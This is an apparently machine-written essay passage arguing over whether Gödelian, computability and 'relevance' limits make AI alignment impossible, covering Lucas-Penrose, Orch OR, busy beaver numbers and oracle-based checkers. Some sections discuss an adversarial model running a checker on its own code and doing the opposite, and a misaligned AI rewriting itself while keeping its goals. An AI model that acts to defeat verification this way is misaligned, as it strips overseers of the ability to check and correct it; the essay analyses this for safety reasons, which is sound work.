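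The third part concerns entropy, which measures uncertainty as, roughly, the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify an outcome. Schlereth claims that entropy becomes infinite when extreme outcomes are common enough, which makes statistical inference unstable. The condition is that α, which describes how quickly the probabilities fall, is at most 1.

α is usually defined so that the probability of a large outcome x is proportional to x^−(1+α). The entropy is then finite for every α above 0. It is a sum of terms roughly proportional to log(x)/x^(1+α), which shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite because logarithms grow more slowly than any positive power of x.

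For example, suppose the probability that a hotel guest asks for at least n towels is 1/n. Half of the guests want exactly one towel, a sixth want two and a twelfth want three. For large n, the probability that a guest wants exactly n towels is close to 1/n², so α is 1. The average number of towels is infinite because a few guests ask for very large numbers of them. But the entropy is only about 2.95 bits, so the butler can identify a guest's request with fewer than four questions on average. If it brings everyone ten towels, about 91% of guests will have enough.

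Schlereth might instead mean that the probability is proportional to x^−α. But if α is 1 or less, no such distribution over unlimited outcomes exists. When α is 1, for instance, the probabilities would be proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. These numbers have no finite sum, so no scaling can make the probabilities add up to 1.

Some other distributions do have infinite entropy, such as one where the probability of x is proportional to 1/(x(log x)²) for whole numbers from 2 upwards. Even then, some finite pile of towels would be enough for 90% of guests, so infinite entropy doesn't make useful prediction impossible.

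In 2026 Schlereth published a related formalization that a computer has checked. People still have to judge whether its definitions and assumptions describe real AI systems, just as a person has to notice when Goldbach's conjecture has been misstated.

### What recent AI systems do in open-ended tasks

Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms "cannot compete with us" in situations that call for common sense or involve ill-defined problems. Developers have since given AI agents many tasks of this kind.

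In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It had to find products, set prices and deal with customers. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A human shopkeeper would have seen at once that the offer mattered. The model also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money.

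By 2026, agents could carry out much longer projects, such as verifying the xv6 operating system, but the researchers had already defined much of that problem in their plan and instructions.

Mathematics is a harder case for Roli and colleagues, who describe mathematical discovery as a series of insights and say that insight "is not algorithmic". GPT-6 Astra's progress towards Goldbach's conjecture is evidence against this. It is weaker evidence against Jaeger's later paper, which lists long proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people.

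Agents still overlook important things, as they did in the sepsis experiment. But those failures depended heavily on how people organised the agents, which would be strange if the failures came from a limit on all algorithms.

These results suggest that algorithms can handle some ill-defined problems, though unreliably. The results cannot refute Jaeger and colleagues, who accept that algorithms can imitate the process of determining relevance and claim only that the imitation will always be incomplete. But unless they identify a task that depends on what is missing, their claim gives engineers no reason to expect any particular failure.

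### Performance and agency

Jaeger's deeper answer is that no level of performance makes an algorithm an agent. He argues that it still acts on behalf of whoever gave it its goal, even a goal as general as completing pieces of text. He suggests calling the whole field "algorithmic mimicry" instead of artificial intelligence.

Jaeger supports this by comparing computers with cells. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its enzymes read the genes that contain the instructions for making those enzymes. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, as the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata showed, but he thinks such a simulation is extremely unlikely to be alive.

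Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism also acts from its own history. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, an online discussion of their paper, replies that language models also have a history, made up of the weights they acquired in training and the text they have processed so far. The commenter suspects that the paper's phrase "historicity of internal organization" just means memory. This reply addresses the paper's point about history but not the one about self-maintenance, since a model doesn't produce its own weights in order to survive.

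Jaeger may be right that algorithms are not agents in the biological sense, but that doesn't determine what they can do. A robot that only mimics a burglar still steals jewellery. The distinction also doesn't support his prediction that algorithms will not compete with people in ill-defined situations, because that prediction is about performance.

### Does alignment require a stake?

The argument from relevance to alignment goes roughly as follows. Things matter to a system only if events can be good or bad for it. Nothing can be good or bad for an algorithm, so human values cannot matter to it. A system cannot reliably pursue human values in new situations if they do not matter to it, so no algorithm can be aligned.

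Most of these critics don't go this far. Schlereth argues only against AGI, as do Roli and colleagues. Jaeger and colleagues come closer by endorsing the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's view that algorithms cannot genuinely care about anything. They also cite Harry Frankfurt, who argued that moral judgements depend on what we already care about, and that trying to base what we care about on principles leads to an infinite regress. But they do not discuss how to align AI.

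Jaeger's conclusion about alignment is almost the opposite of "unsolvable". He considers an unaligned autonomous AGI extremely unlikely, and understands alignment as adjusting powerful tools to human needs. He calls this an urgent practical problem that people will have to solve by social and political means, and partly by better design.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies the frame problem to any method that aligns an AI by having it optimise for a formal statement of values, such as a reward function, a set of written principles or a learned model of people's preferences. Spizzirri argues that no such statement will keep fitting the new circumstances that advanced AI creates, and concludes that these methods cannot produce robust alignment by themselves. People could still revise an AI's values when circumstances change, as countries amend their constitutions, provided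 that they noticed the need in time and the AI allowed it.

The claim that alignment requires a stake faces a more basic difficulty, which is that a con artist can know what his victims value without caring about them. He has a stake in his own life, but he tracks what is relevant to their goals. If an algorithm can do the same, it can find out what matters to people even though nothing matters to it. Whether it then uses this knowledge in their interest is the inner alignment problem again, which the regress argument does not settle.

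A stake in its own survival wouldn't make a system care about people either. Bacteria have such a stake, and some kill us. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, warns against assuming that intelligent systems will preserve themselves, pursue their own goals and resist constraints as living creatures do. If AI need not have these drives, its lack of a stake could make it safer, because a system that doesn't mind being switched off has one less reason to prevent it.

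## Gödel, consciousness and non-computable minds

The arguments from relevance start from what living things do, but an older argument that minds can do more than algorithms starts from logic. The British philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and Roger Penrose, a mathematician who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Neither was writing about AI safety. Darren Edwards of Swansea University has since combined a conclusion like Penrose's with a claim about empathy to argue that algorithms alone cannot align an AGI.

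### The Lucas-Penrose argument

For any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence, G(F), that is true if and only if F does not prove it. Lucas describes such sentences as ones "which we can see to be true", in a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose my mathematical reasoning is an algorithm. Then some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that I can establish.
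2. My reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. I can see that G(F) is true, because it is true if F does not prove it, and F does not.
5. So I can establish a statement that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1.
6. The same reasoning works for any F, so my mathematical reasoning is not an algorithm.

Lucas thought of this as a contest. His opponent names a machine supposedly equivalent to Lucas's mind, and Lucas responds with that machine's Gödel sentence.

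Writing down G(F) takes no insight, since a program can do it for any F. The program could also add G(F) to F as a new axiom. Lucas would answer that the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove either. But people have sentences like this too. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered one for Lucas, roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone except Lucas can say so, but nobody concludes from this that other people have a mental power he lacked.

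### How would I know that I am consistent?

The weak point is step 4. Gödel's proof establishes that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this if-then statement as well as I can. To assert G(F) itself, I also have to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. If F describes everything I could ever prove, it may be too complicated for me to establish its consistency. Suppose a neuroscientist hands me a billion pages of code and tells me that this is how I do mathematics. I can't tell whether the code will ever produce a contradiction. Believing that my own reasoning is consistent doesn't help much, because I also can't tell whether the code describes me.

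In a 1990 comment on Penrose's first book, the logician George Boolos argued that mathematicians cannot simply see that even standard set theory is consistent, though they understand it far better than their own brains. Some very good logicians have been wrong about the consistency of their own systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege that he had found a contradiction in the system on which Frege had hoped to base arithmetic. Willard Van Orman Quine published a system in 1940 that J. Barkley Rosser soon showed to be inconsistent.

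Solomon Feferman, another logician, found several technical mistakes in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose replied that his argument still held after they were corrected. Feferman also doubted that a system deriving theorems from fixed axioms was a good model of a mathematician, even if the brain is a machine. Mathematicians guess, follow analogies, make mistakes and backtrack. A program that worked like this would sometimes produce false statements, so step 2 would not apply to all of its output. Turing had remarked in 1947 that a machine cannot be intelligent if we expect it to be infallible.

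Penrose replies that such slips don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and his argument concerns what they would regard as unassailable after careful reflection. He thinks it unreasonable to suppose that their best methods are unsound, or that they follow an algorithm too complicated for anyone to know. He argues that natural selection is unlikely to have produced a hidden algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our ancestors had no use for one. And if engineers built a robot mathematician, he says, they would know its learning procedure, so they could work out its formal system and show the robot its own Gödel sentence.

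However, abilities that evolved for one purpose can serve another, as our fingers do when we play the piano. The point about robots has become less convincing, because developers now know exactly how they train a language model and still cannot establish that its mathematical conclusions are all true, or even consistent with one another.

### Chalmers's objection to Penrose's second argument

Another of Penrose's arguments doesn't require anyone to identify F first. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* quotes its starting point, "the assumption that I am F". I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F". G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should be able to do the same. The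 assumption therefore leads to a contradiction, whatever F is.

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the claim to know one's own soundness, not from the assumption that one is a machine. The sentence "I will never be certain of this sentence" shows why. If I am certain of it, it is false. But I supposedly know that everything I am certain of is true, so I can't be certain of it, which makes it true. I have now proved it, so I am certain of it after all. This reasoning doesn't assume that the mind is an algorithm, so a non-computable mind that was certain of its own soundness would have the same problem. The problem is closely related to Löb's theorem, which implies that a robot butler can't prove that its own proofs are reliable.

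Penrose answered that his argument needs only a narrow class of beliefs, such as the belief that a particular computation never stops. This blocks the paradox, because a sentence about what I am certain of is not obviously in that class. But he still has to assume that mathematicians know their beliefs in that class are sound. A consistent machine that knows which machine it is cannot know this about itself. Someone who thinks people are machines will therefore say that people don't know it either, and Boolos's examples suggest this is at least possible.

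A weaker conclusion survives all these objections. If I am a consistent algorithm, I can't know both which algorithm I am and that it is consistent. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, though his theorems don't rule out the second.

Arguments from Gödel to alignment claim that algorithms have a limit and that people are exempt from it. The first claim is a theorem, which states that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own Gödel sentence. Nobody has established the second claim, that people can do the equivalent. It is also unclear why an AI would need to see the truth of its own Gödel sentence in order to treat people well.

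### Quantum collapses in neurons

If Penrose is right, some process in the brain must be impossible for any algorithm to simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide such a process, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping track of a number for each possible state. With 50 quantum bits there are already about 10¹⁵ of these numbers, but the calculation still finishes. Edwards's *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* (2025) goes through a proof that the computer can save memory by recalculating the numbers as it needs them. Quantum computers may be much faster at some tasks, but they do not solve the halting problem.

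Penrose therefore relies on physics that nobody has yet worked out. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, meaning a combination of states such as being in two places at once. A measurement gives only one of these states, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose attributes this to gravity. A mass in two places would curve spacetime in two ways, and he thinks this is unstable, so the superposition collapses by itself after a time that depends on the masses involved. He conjectures that the outcome is not computable.

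Together with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he placed these collapses in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. According to their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), moments of consciousness occur when superpositions in the microtubules of neurons collapse. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics* raises the objection that random collapses should produce noise instead of orderly thought. Hameroff and Penrose answer that the arrangement of the microtubules biases the outcomes. But randomness, biased or not, isn't enough to let the mind do what no computer can, as Penrose's argument requires. If a computer that can flip coins answers each question of some kind correctly more than half the time, an ordinary computer can find the right answers by working through all the possible flips. The outcomes would have to follow a pattern that is neither random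 nor computable, and Orch OR does not specify one.

The evidence for the theory is thin. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last around 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues redid the calculation with different assumptions and got between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, still shorter than the time a neuron takes to fire. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that collapses might give off, and in 2020 they reported results that rule out the simplest version of a closely related theory of gravitational collapse.

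In a more favourable result from 2024, rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, as Hameroff had long maintained. But microtubules also carry out ordinary tasks in neurons, such as transport, so the drug may not have acted on any quantum process. Even a quantum process in microtubules could be computable.

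### From empathy to non-computable physics

In *A functional contextual, observer-centric, quantum mechanical, and neuro-symbolic approach*, Edwards (2024) began with empathy. His N-Frame model draws on relational frame theory, a psychological account of language in which people learn to relate things to each other, including "I" to "you" and "here" to "there". These relations let a person take someone else's point of view. Edwards proposed adding this kind of symbolic reasoning to language models, and suggested that an AI might also need to be conscious, because "being able to qualitatively feel the pain of others" may support compassion.

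In 2024 Edwards hoped that a language model extended in this way could become conscious. The 2025 paper is much more pessimistic about ordinary computers, suggesting that an AI based only on Turing computation "would be unable to be conscious in any way". Edwards (2026), in *The Observer-Centric Universe, Quantum Mechanics and the Path to AGI Alignment*, connects the two ideas. The book's description presents the algorithmic approach to conscious and empathic AI as "fundamentally limited". Together, these works suggest the following argument:

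1. A safe AGI needs empathy for people.
2. Empathy of the right kind includes feeling what others feel, which requires consciousness.
3. Every conscious observer contains a process that no Turing machine can compute.
4. An AI that only runs algorithms contains no such process, so it cannot be conscious.
5. Algorithms alone therefore cannot make an AGI safe.

This doesn't make alignment unsolvable in every sense. Edwards allows for the possibility of a machine that uses non-computable physics, and the book ends by considering how conscious AI could encourage trust and moral behaviour.

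The third step is Postulate 10 of the 2025 paper. Edwards criticises Penrose for relying on speculative physics, but then assumes that conscious observers can perform hypercomputation, without evidence that it exists. The fourth step follows from this assumption and so cannot support it.

Postulate 10 is in tension with the paper's Axiom 5, the Church-Turing thesis. Edwards reconciles them by dividing the observer into two parts, one that follows algorithms and one that does not. This is consistent, since the Church-Turing thesis is about effective methods and doesn't rule out other kinds of processes. But Edwards later treats observation, information processing and collapse as algorithmic, and infers that "the entire self-referential system is Turing-computable", though its behaviour may be computationally irreducible. If that is right, a computer could simulate conscious observers step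 by step, and the postulate is false.

### The revised Church-Turing thesis

In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, Edwards conjectures a revision of the Church-Turing thesis in which most physical processes are computable, but spacetime may contain structures that are not, especially where quantum gravity or conscious observers are involved. Edwards expresses this as O(x) = f(x) + H(x), where O is something physicists can observe, f is a computable function and H is a hypercomputational term.

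If H is non-computable, then so is O, because otherwise an algorithm could calculate H by subtracting f from O. But including a non-computable H in the equation gives no reason to think that one exists.

In this conjecture, Edwards denies the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis about physical systems. Turing's thesis is about what a human clerk can compute, and non-computable physics would leave it intact. Even if the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is false, it doesn't follow that brains use the non-computable part of physics.

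Edwards suggests looking for black hole radiation, quantum measurements or thought processes that exceed what algorithms can do. Such a test probably could not succeed on its own, because a program can reproduce any finite record of measurements by storing and printing it. Physicists could only infer non-computability from a well-supported theory that implied it.

The 2024 paper proposes a different test, based on the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a pattern of stripes. If a detector records which slit each particle of light goes through, the stripes disappear. The parapsychologist Dean Radin and his colleagues asked people to imagine watching the slits, and reported that this slightly weakened the pattern. Edwards wants to find out whether an AI could weaken the pattern too, and hopes for a result with a one in 3.5 million probability of arising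 by chance.

Such a number would rule out luck but not faulty equipment. Edwards says that Radin's results need much more replication. In 2019 Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried published one attempt, a study of 10,000 trials that Radin had carried out without knowing the conditions. It did not confirm the original effect, and it found a statistically significant effect in a set of trials with no participants. Even a genuine effect would not show whether the mind producing it was computable.

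### P versus NP is about speed

The book's description also links non-computable consciousness to P ≠ NP, the conjecture behind the results on how hard neural networks are to verify. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether a proposed assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies every clause.

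Every problem in NP is computable. A short program can solve any 3-SAT puzzle by trying all the choices. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ choices, so the program may take trillions of years, but it will finish with the right answer. The halting problem is different because there is no finite list of possibilities to check. If P ≠ NP, some computable problems have no fast algorithm, but it would not follow that anything is non-computable, in the mind or elsewhere. A proof that P = NP would not show that consciousness is computable either.

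Edwards (2025) offers a proof of the conjecture in *Toward P ≠ NP*. The proof assigns each computation an algebraic measure called a rank. It is supposed to show that every polynomial-time computation has a low rank and that certain 3-SAT puzzles have a high one, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them all. Edwards writes that acceptance depends on scrutiny by other researchers and, ideally, a computer check. Traders evidently still considered the question open in November 2026, when prediction markets gave it a better than even chance of being resolved before 2028, according to a report cited in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

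The proof could be correct and still not help the argument about consciousness. In an appendix, Edwards interprets P ≠ NP as the claim that some truths have a structure that "cannot be resolved by any finite observer". He defines a finite observer as a procedure that runs in polynomial time, so the claim does not cover all finite minds or machines. The program that tries all 10³⁰ choices is finite in the ordinary sense and solves the puzzle, but it is too slow to count as a finite observer under this definition.

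The exemption claim fails here as well. People are conscious, and nobody has shown that this helps them solve large 3-SAT puzzles quickly.

### Does acting well require feeling?

The first two steps of the argument don't depend on exotic physics, and many people would find them plausible. Someone who winces when a child falls over is likely to help the child up. People with psychopathic traits often understand what others feel but are less moved by it, and some of them do great harm. Con artists also know what their victims want. Knowing what people feel or want is evidently not enough to make someone treat them well.

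But feeling what others feel isn't enough either. A robot butler that suffered whenever a guest suffered could get relief by avoiding sick guests. Strong empathy for one person can also be unfair to others. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, participants read about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment. Those who had imagined how she felt were more likely to move her ahead of other children, some of whom needed the treatment more. The psychologist Paul Bloom uses this experiment to argue that a more detached concern for people's welfare is a better moral guide than sharing their feelings.

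People can also act well when the feeling is missing. Immanuel Kant imagined a man whose grief has destroyed his sympathy, but who still helps people in need because he thinks it is his duty. A tired nurse at the end of a night shift may be in a similar position. These cases show that people who know what someone needs can provide it without sharing that person's feelings. They don't show that an unconscious machine could act well, because the man and the nurse are both conscious.

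A machine needs something that plays this role, though Edwards hasn't shown that only a feeling can play it. Whether training can supply it is the inner alignment problem again. If a butler reliably noticed that a guest was in pain, fetched help and stayed with him, it would be serving him as he wished even if it felt nothing. The guest might still want real sympathy, which the butler could not give him, but that is a different loss from being locked in his room.

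Edwards could answer that an unfeeling machine would eventually fail in some unfamiliar situation. That would be an important prediction, but N-Frame doesn't identify the situation, or explain why computing something that no Turing machine can compute would make anyone kinder. Edwards made a more modest claim in 2024, that consciousness may support compassion, which doesn't imply that it is required.

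### What AI has done in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI repeatedly discovered deep mathematics, which it should have trouble doing if mathematical discovery depends on non-algorithmic insight, as Penrose's view suggests. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution in September to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, the company released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

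The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the Lean code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and they ran the proof through several checkers. Two of these checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those guarantees depend on the assumption that set theory is consistent. As Boolos pointed out, mathematicians rely on this assumption without being able to see that it is true.

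Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof, works for Anthropic and had guided its model Claude for months. In his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he credits himself with planning to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and with finding the right setting for the real problem, but he also writes, "Claude far outpaced me". Claude suggested, among other things, building a chain of transformations called theta lifts, whose length grows as the square root of the quantity under study. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

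Someone who shares Penrose's view could credit the decisive insight to Alpöge. This is harder with the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators, which transform one point of a space into another. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator in a large class on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller subspace into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

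Blind search cannot explain a result like this, because there are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible texts the length of a five-page paper, assuming 10,000 characters and an alphabet of 50 symbols. The model must have had some way of recognising promising ideas, and it ran on ordinary computers. It learned from the work of human mathematicians, as human mathematicians do themselves. These results are strong evidence against the expectation that discovery needs a non-algorithmic faculty.

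The machine proofs that passed the checkers do not refute the Lucas-Penrose argument. They are proofs in a formal system, so a program that listed every proof in that system would eventually have reached them, and no theorem implied that machines could not find them. The argument concerns the Gödel sentence, which a given system cannot prove. Its weakness is that it depends on the assumption that people know their own reasoning is sound, and solving more problems makes that assumption neither more nor less plausible.

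Penrose could also say that proving a theorem is different from understanding it. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres notes that the computer checks do not explain it. But in that case, a lack of understanding would not have prevented the discovery. This matters for alignment because what a machine works out can endanger people whether or not the machine understands it.

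The results don't show whether Claude is conscious. If it isn't, a system can make deep mathematical discoveries without consciousness. If it is, an algorithm can be conscious, and both Penrose and Edwards are wrong about what consciousness requires.

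## Whether the limits bind alignment more than capability

Most of the critics discussed so far name something algorithms supposedly lack and explain why alignment requires it. Few show that an algorithm could become generally intelligent without it (the capability claim), or that people have it (the exemption claim).

### If general intelligence needs the same ingredient

If general intelligence requires the ingredient that algorithms supposedly lack, there will never be an algorithmic AGI to align. Narrow AI, such as a program that designs viruses, could still be dangerous, but showing that nobody can align it would require a different argument.

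Relying on this for safety would be unwise. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for one side of a debate book, Rapaport (2022) points out that computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable. No such argument is as widely accepted as the halting proof.

If an algorithm can become generally intelligent without the ingredient, the critic has to explain why alignment requires it. One explanation is that competence doesn't require understanding. Natural selection produced eyes without understanding optics, and a machine might learn to run a hotel without understanding why people go on holiday. But it might also learn to treat the guests well without understanding why that matters, so the critic still needs a reason to think that good behaviour is unlike other competent behaviour.

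Training on results may correct a system's beliefs more reliably than its goals. A robot butler that is wrong about the weight of a trolley gets evidence of the mistake as soon as it pushes, but if it has the wrong goal, it may never get such evidence unless a person notices and objects. This could make alignment lag behind capability, though people can supply some of the missing feedback, at least where they can recognise bad behaviour.

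Another explanation relies on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, making an AI cleverer will not by itself make it kinder. But it is hard to use the thesis to argue that alignment is impossible, because the goal of serving people well can presumably go with high intelligence too, unless human values are a special exception. Someone who rejects the thesis, as Melanie Mitchell is inclined to, may have to give up the capability claim instead.

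### Finding a champion and proving that nothing beats it

The best argument that the limits bind alignment more than capability is that capability often requires only occasional success, whereas safety requires avoiding some failures every time. A mathematician is brilliant even if only one attempt in a hundred yields a great theorem, but an AI butler that locks the guests in on one night in a hundred is dangerous.

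The search for busy beavers shows how much these two tasks can differ in difficulty. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols run forever when started on a blank tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the others takes before it stops. Once Marxen and Buntrock had found the five-state machine that takes S(5) steps, anyone with a computer could run it and watch it stop. Proving that it held the record took another 35 years, because someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

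*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers found the value. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in irrelevant ways, which left 181,385,789 to examine. The researchers wrote programs called deciders, each of which can settle whether the machines in a large family stop. Most deciders try to show that a machine never stops by finding a set of situations that includes its starting position, contains none in which it stops, and has no way out under the machine's rules. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. The researchers checked the whole argument with the proof assistant Coq.

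So a guarantee can be much harder to get than a discovery. The researchers still got a guarantee for machines that nobody had designed to be easy to check, and an engineer has the further advantage of choosing the design. The asymmetry also has little to do with algorithms in particular, since it is likewise harder to show that a bridge will never fall down than to drive across it once.

These limits can hinder even a misaligned AI. If the AI wanted to rewrite itself and be certain of keeping its goals, it would need a guarantee about its successor, which Löb's theorem makes difficult to prove. However, it might accept a risk that people would not.

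### Can people find every busy beaver number?

No algorithm can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether a given n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. This would solve the blank-tape version of the halting problem, which is also undecidable.

*A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2005), by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, uses a closely related function to argue that people can do what algorithms cannot. The argument is roughly that people have found the first few values and, whenever they have found one, can eventually find the next, so they can find every value, which no algorithm can do. The paper calls the argument "formidable, not conclusive".

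The Busy Beaver values people have already found don't support the conclusion, since a program can print 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The conclusion depends on the claim that people can always find the next value. Researchers proved the fifth value more than 40 years after Allen Brady published the proof of the fourth, and they relied on programs for all but a handful of the machines.

The sixth value is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The longest-running six-state machine known to stop takes more steps than the value of a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. The number of twos in that tower equals the value of another such tower, which contains 65,536 twos.

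One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, amounts to a simple puzzle. Start with 8 and keep multiplying by 1½, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops if and only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as in coin tosses, this will almost certainly never happen, but neither human insight nor computer power has produced a proof.

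People may still solve the six-state case, since earlier predictions about smaller cases were too pessimistic. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the game, called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

At some point, though, standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, can no longer prove the values of S. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory and stops if it finds one. Anyone who knew S(748) could in principle run this machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that set theory is consistent. Set theory, if consistent, cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, conjectures that it cannot prove even the value of S(20). To go further, people would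 need new axioms and some way of knowing that these were true, and the Lucas-Penrose argument ran into the same problem.

People aren't visibly ahead of algorithms on the cases within reach, either. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean. Its September edition reports that the list of undecided six-state machines shrank from 964 to 797 that month, largely because of AI solvers. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), which uses the busy beaver problem to test whether AI can make discoveries on its own, concludes that mathematical creativity is open-ended. No fixed method will ever settle every case, so mathematicians will always need new ideas, whether from people or machines.

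### Answers that are right in the end

People might be able to solve the halting problem in one sense, but computers can solve it in that sense too. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) discusses trial-and-error machines, which may change their answers. Such a machine can first answer that a program "runs forever" and then run it. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "stops", so its last answer is always right.

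Any laptop can run a program, answer "runs forever", and change the answer if the program halts. But as long as the answer is "runs forever", nobody knows whether it is final. A safety inspector who worked this way would call an AI butler safe until it did something harmful, such as locking the guests in, and only then change the verdict. People learn a lot by correcting their mistakes, but this doesn't help with a mistake they can't undo.

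### Trust without proof

The undecidability of alignment applies to people as well. A person can work through any program with pencil and paper. For each program T, imagine a hotel night porter who has resolved to run T this way and to lock the guests in if T ever stops. If the porters live forever and never run out of paper, no algorithm can decide which of them are safe.

Hotels employ night porters without proof that they will never do anything terrible. The owner checks references, knows that very few people want to lock up strangers, and can call the police if something goes wrong. Nobody has such a proof for a nurse or a parent either, so if alignment required certainty, every person would count as unaligned.

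This doesn't mean AI deserves the trust we give to porters. As Graff argues, some of our evidence about people comes from our shared biology and upbringing. And a bad porter can lock up only one hotel, while a million AI butlers running the same program may all share the same flaw.

But engineers can also collect evidence about an AI that nobody could collect about a human porter. They can restore it to an earlier state, run it through the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and examine its internal workings.

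### A checker with an oracle

Many of the critics suggest that alignment needs something beyond computation. Computability theorists can study what such an addition would achieve. They use an oracle, an imaginary black box that correctly answers whether any ordinary program stops on a given input. Turing introduced machines with oracles in the 1930s, and *Hypercomputation* (2012) describes them as the first model of a hypercomputer.

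A checker with an oracle could decide whether any ordinary AI program ever gives an unacceptable output, assuming a computable judge function:

1. Write a search program that runs the AI on all possible inputs, a few more steps at a time, and stops if the judge function rejects an output.
2. Ask the oracle whether the search program stops.

If the oracle's answer is no, the AI never gives an unacceptable output. HaltHarm would no longer be a problem. (Even this checker could not always tell whether an AI gives an acceptable answer to every input, since an AI that stayed silent on some input would not make the search stop. Deciding that requires a stronger oracle.)

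If the AI has the same oracle, it can run any oracle-based checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, just as the adversarial model M′ did to an ordinary verifier. As *Hypercomputation* explains, a hypercomputer cannot solve the halting problem for machines of its own class. A checker with a stronger oracle could cover machines that have the first one, but the problem would return if the AI got the stronger oracle too.

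A non-computable process therefore helps with checking only if the checker has it and the AI does not. If Edwards were right that conscious minds contain such a process, giving one to an AI could make the AI harder to check.

### Machines with bodies, needs and a childhood

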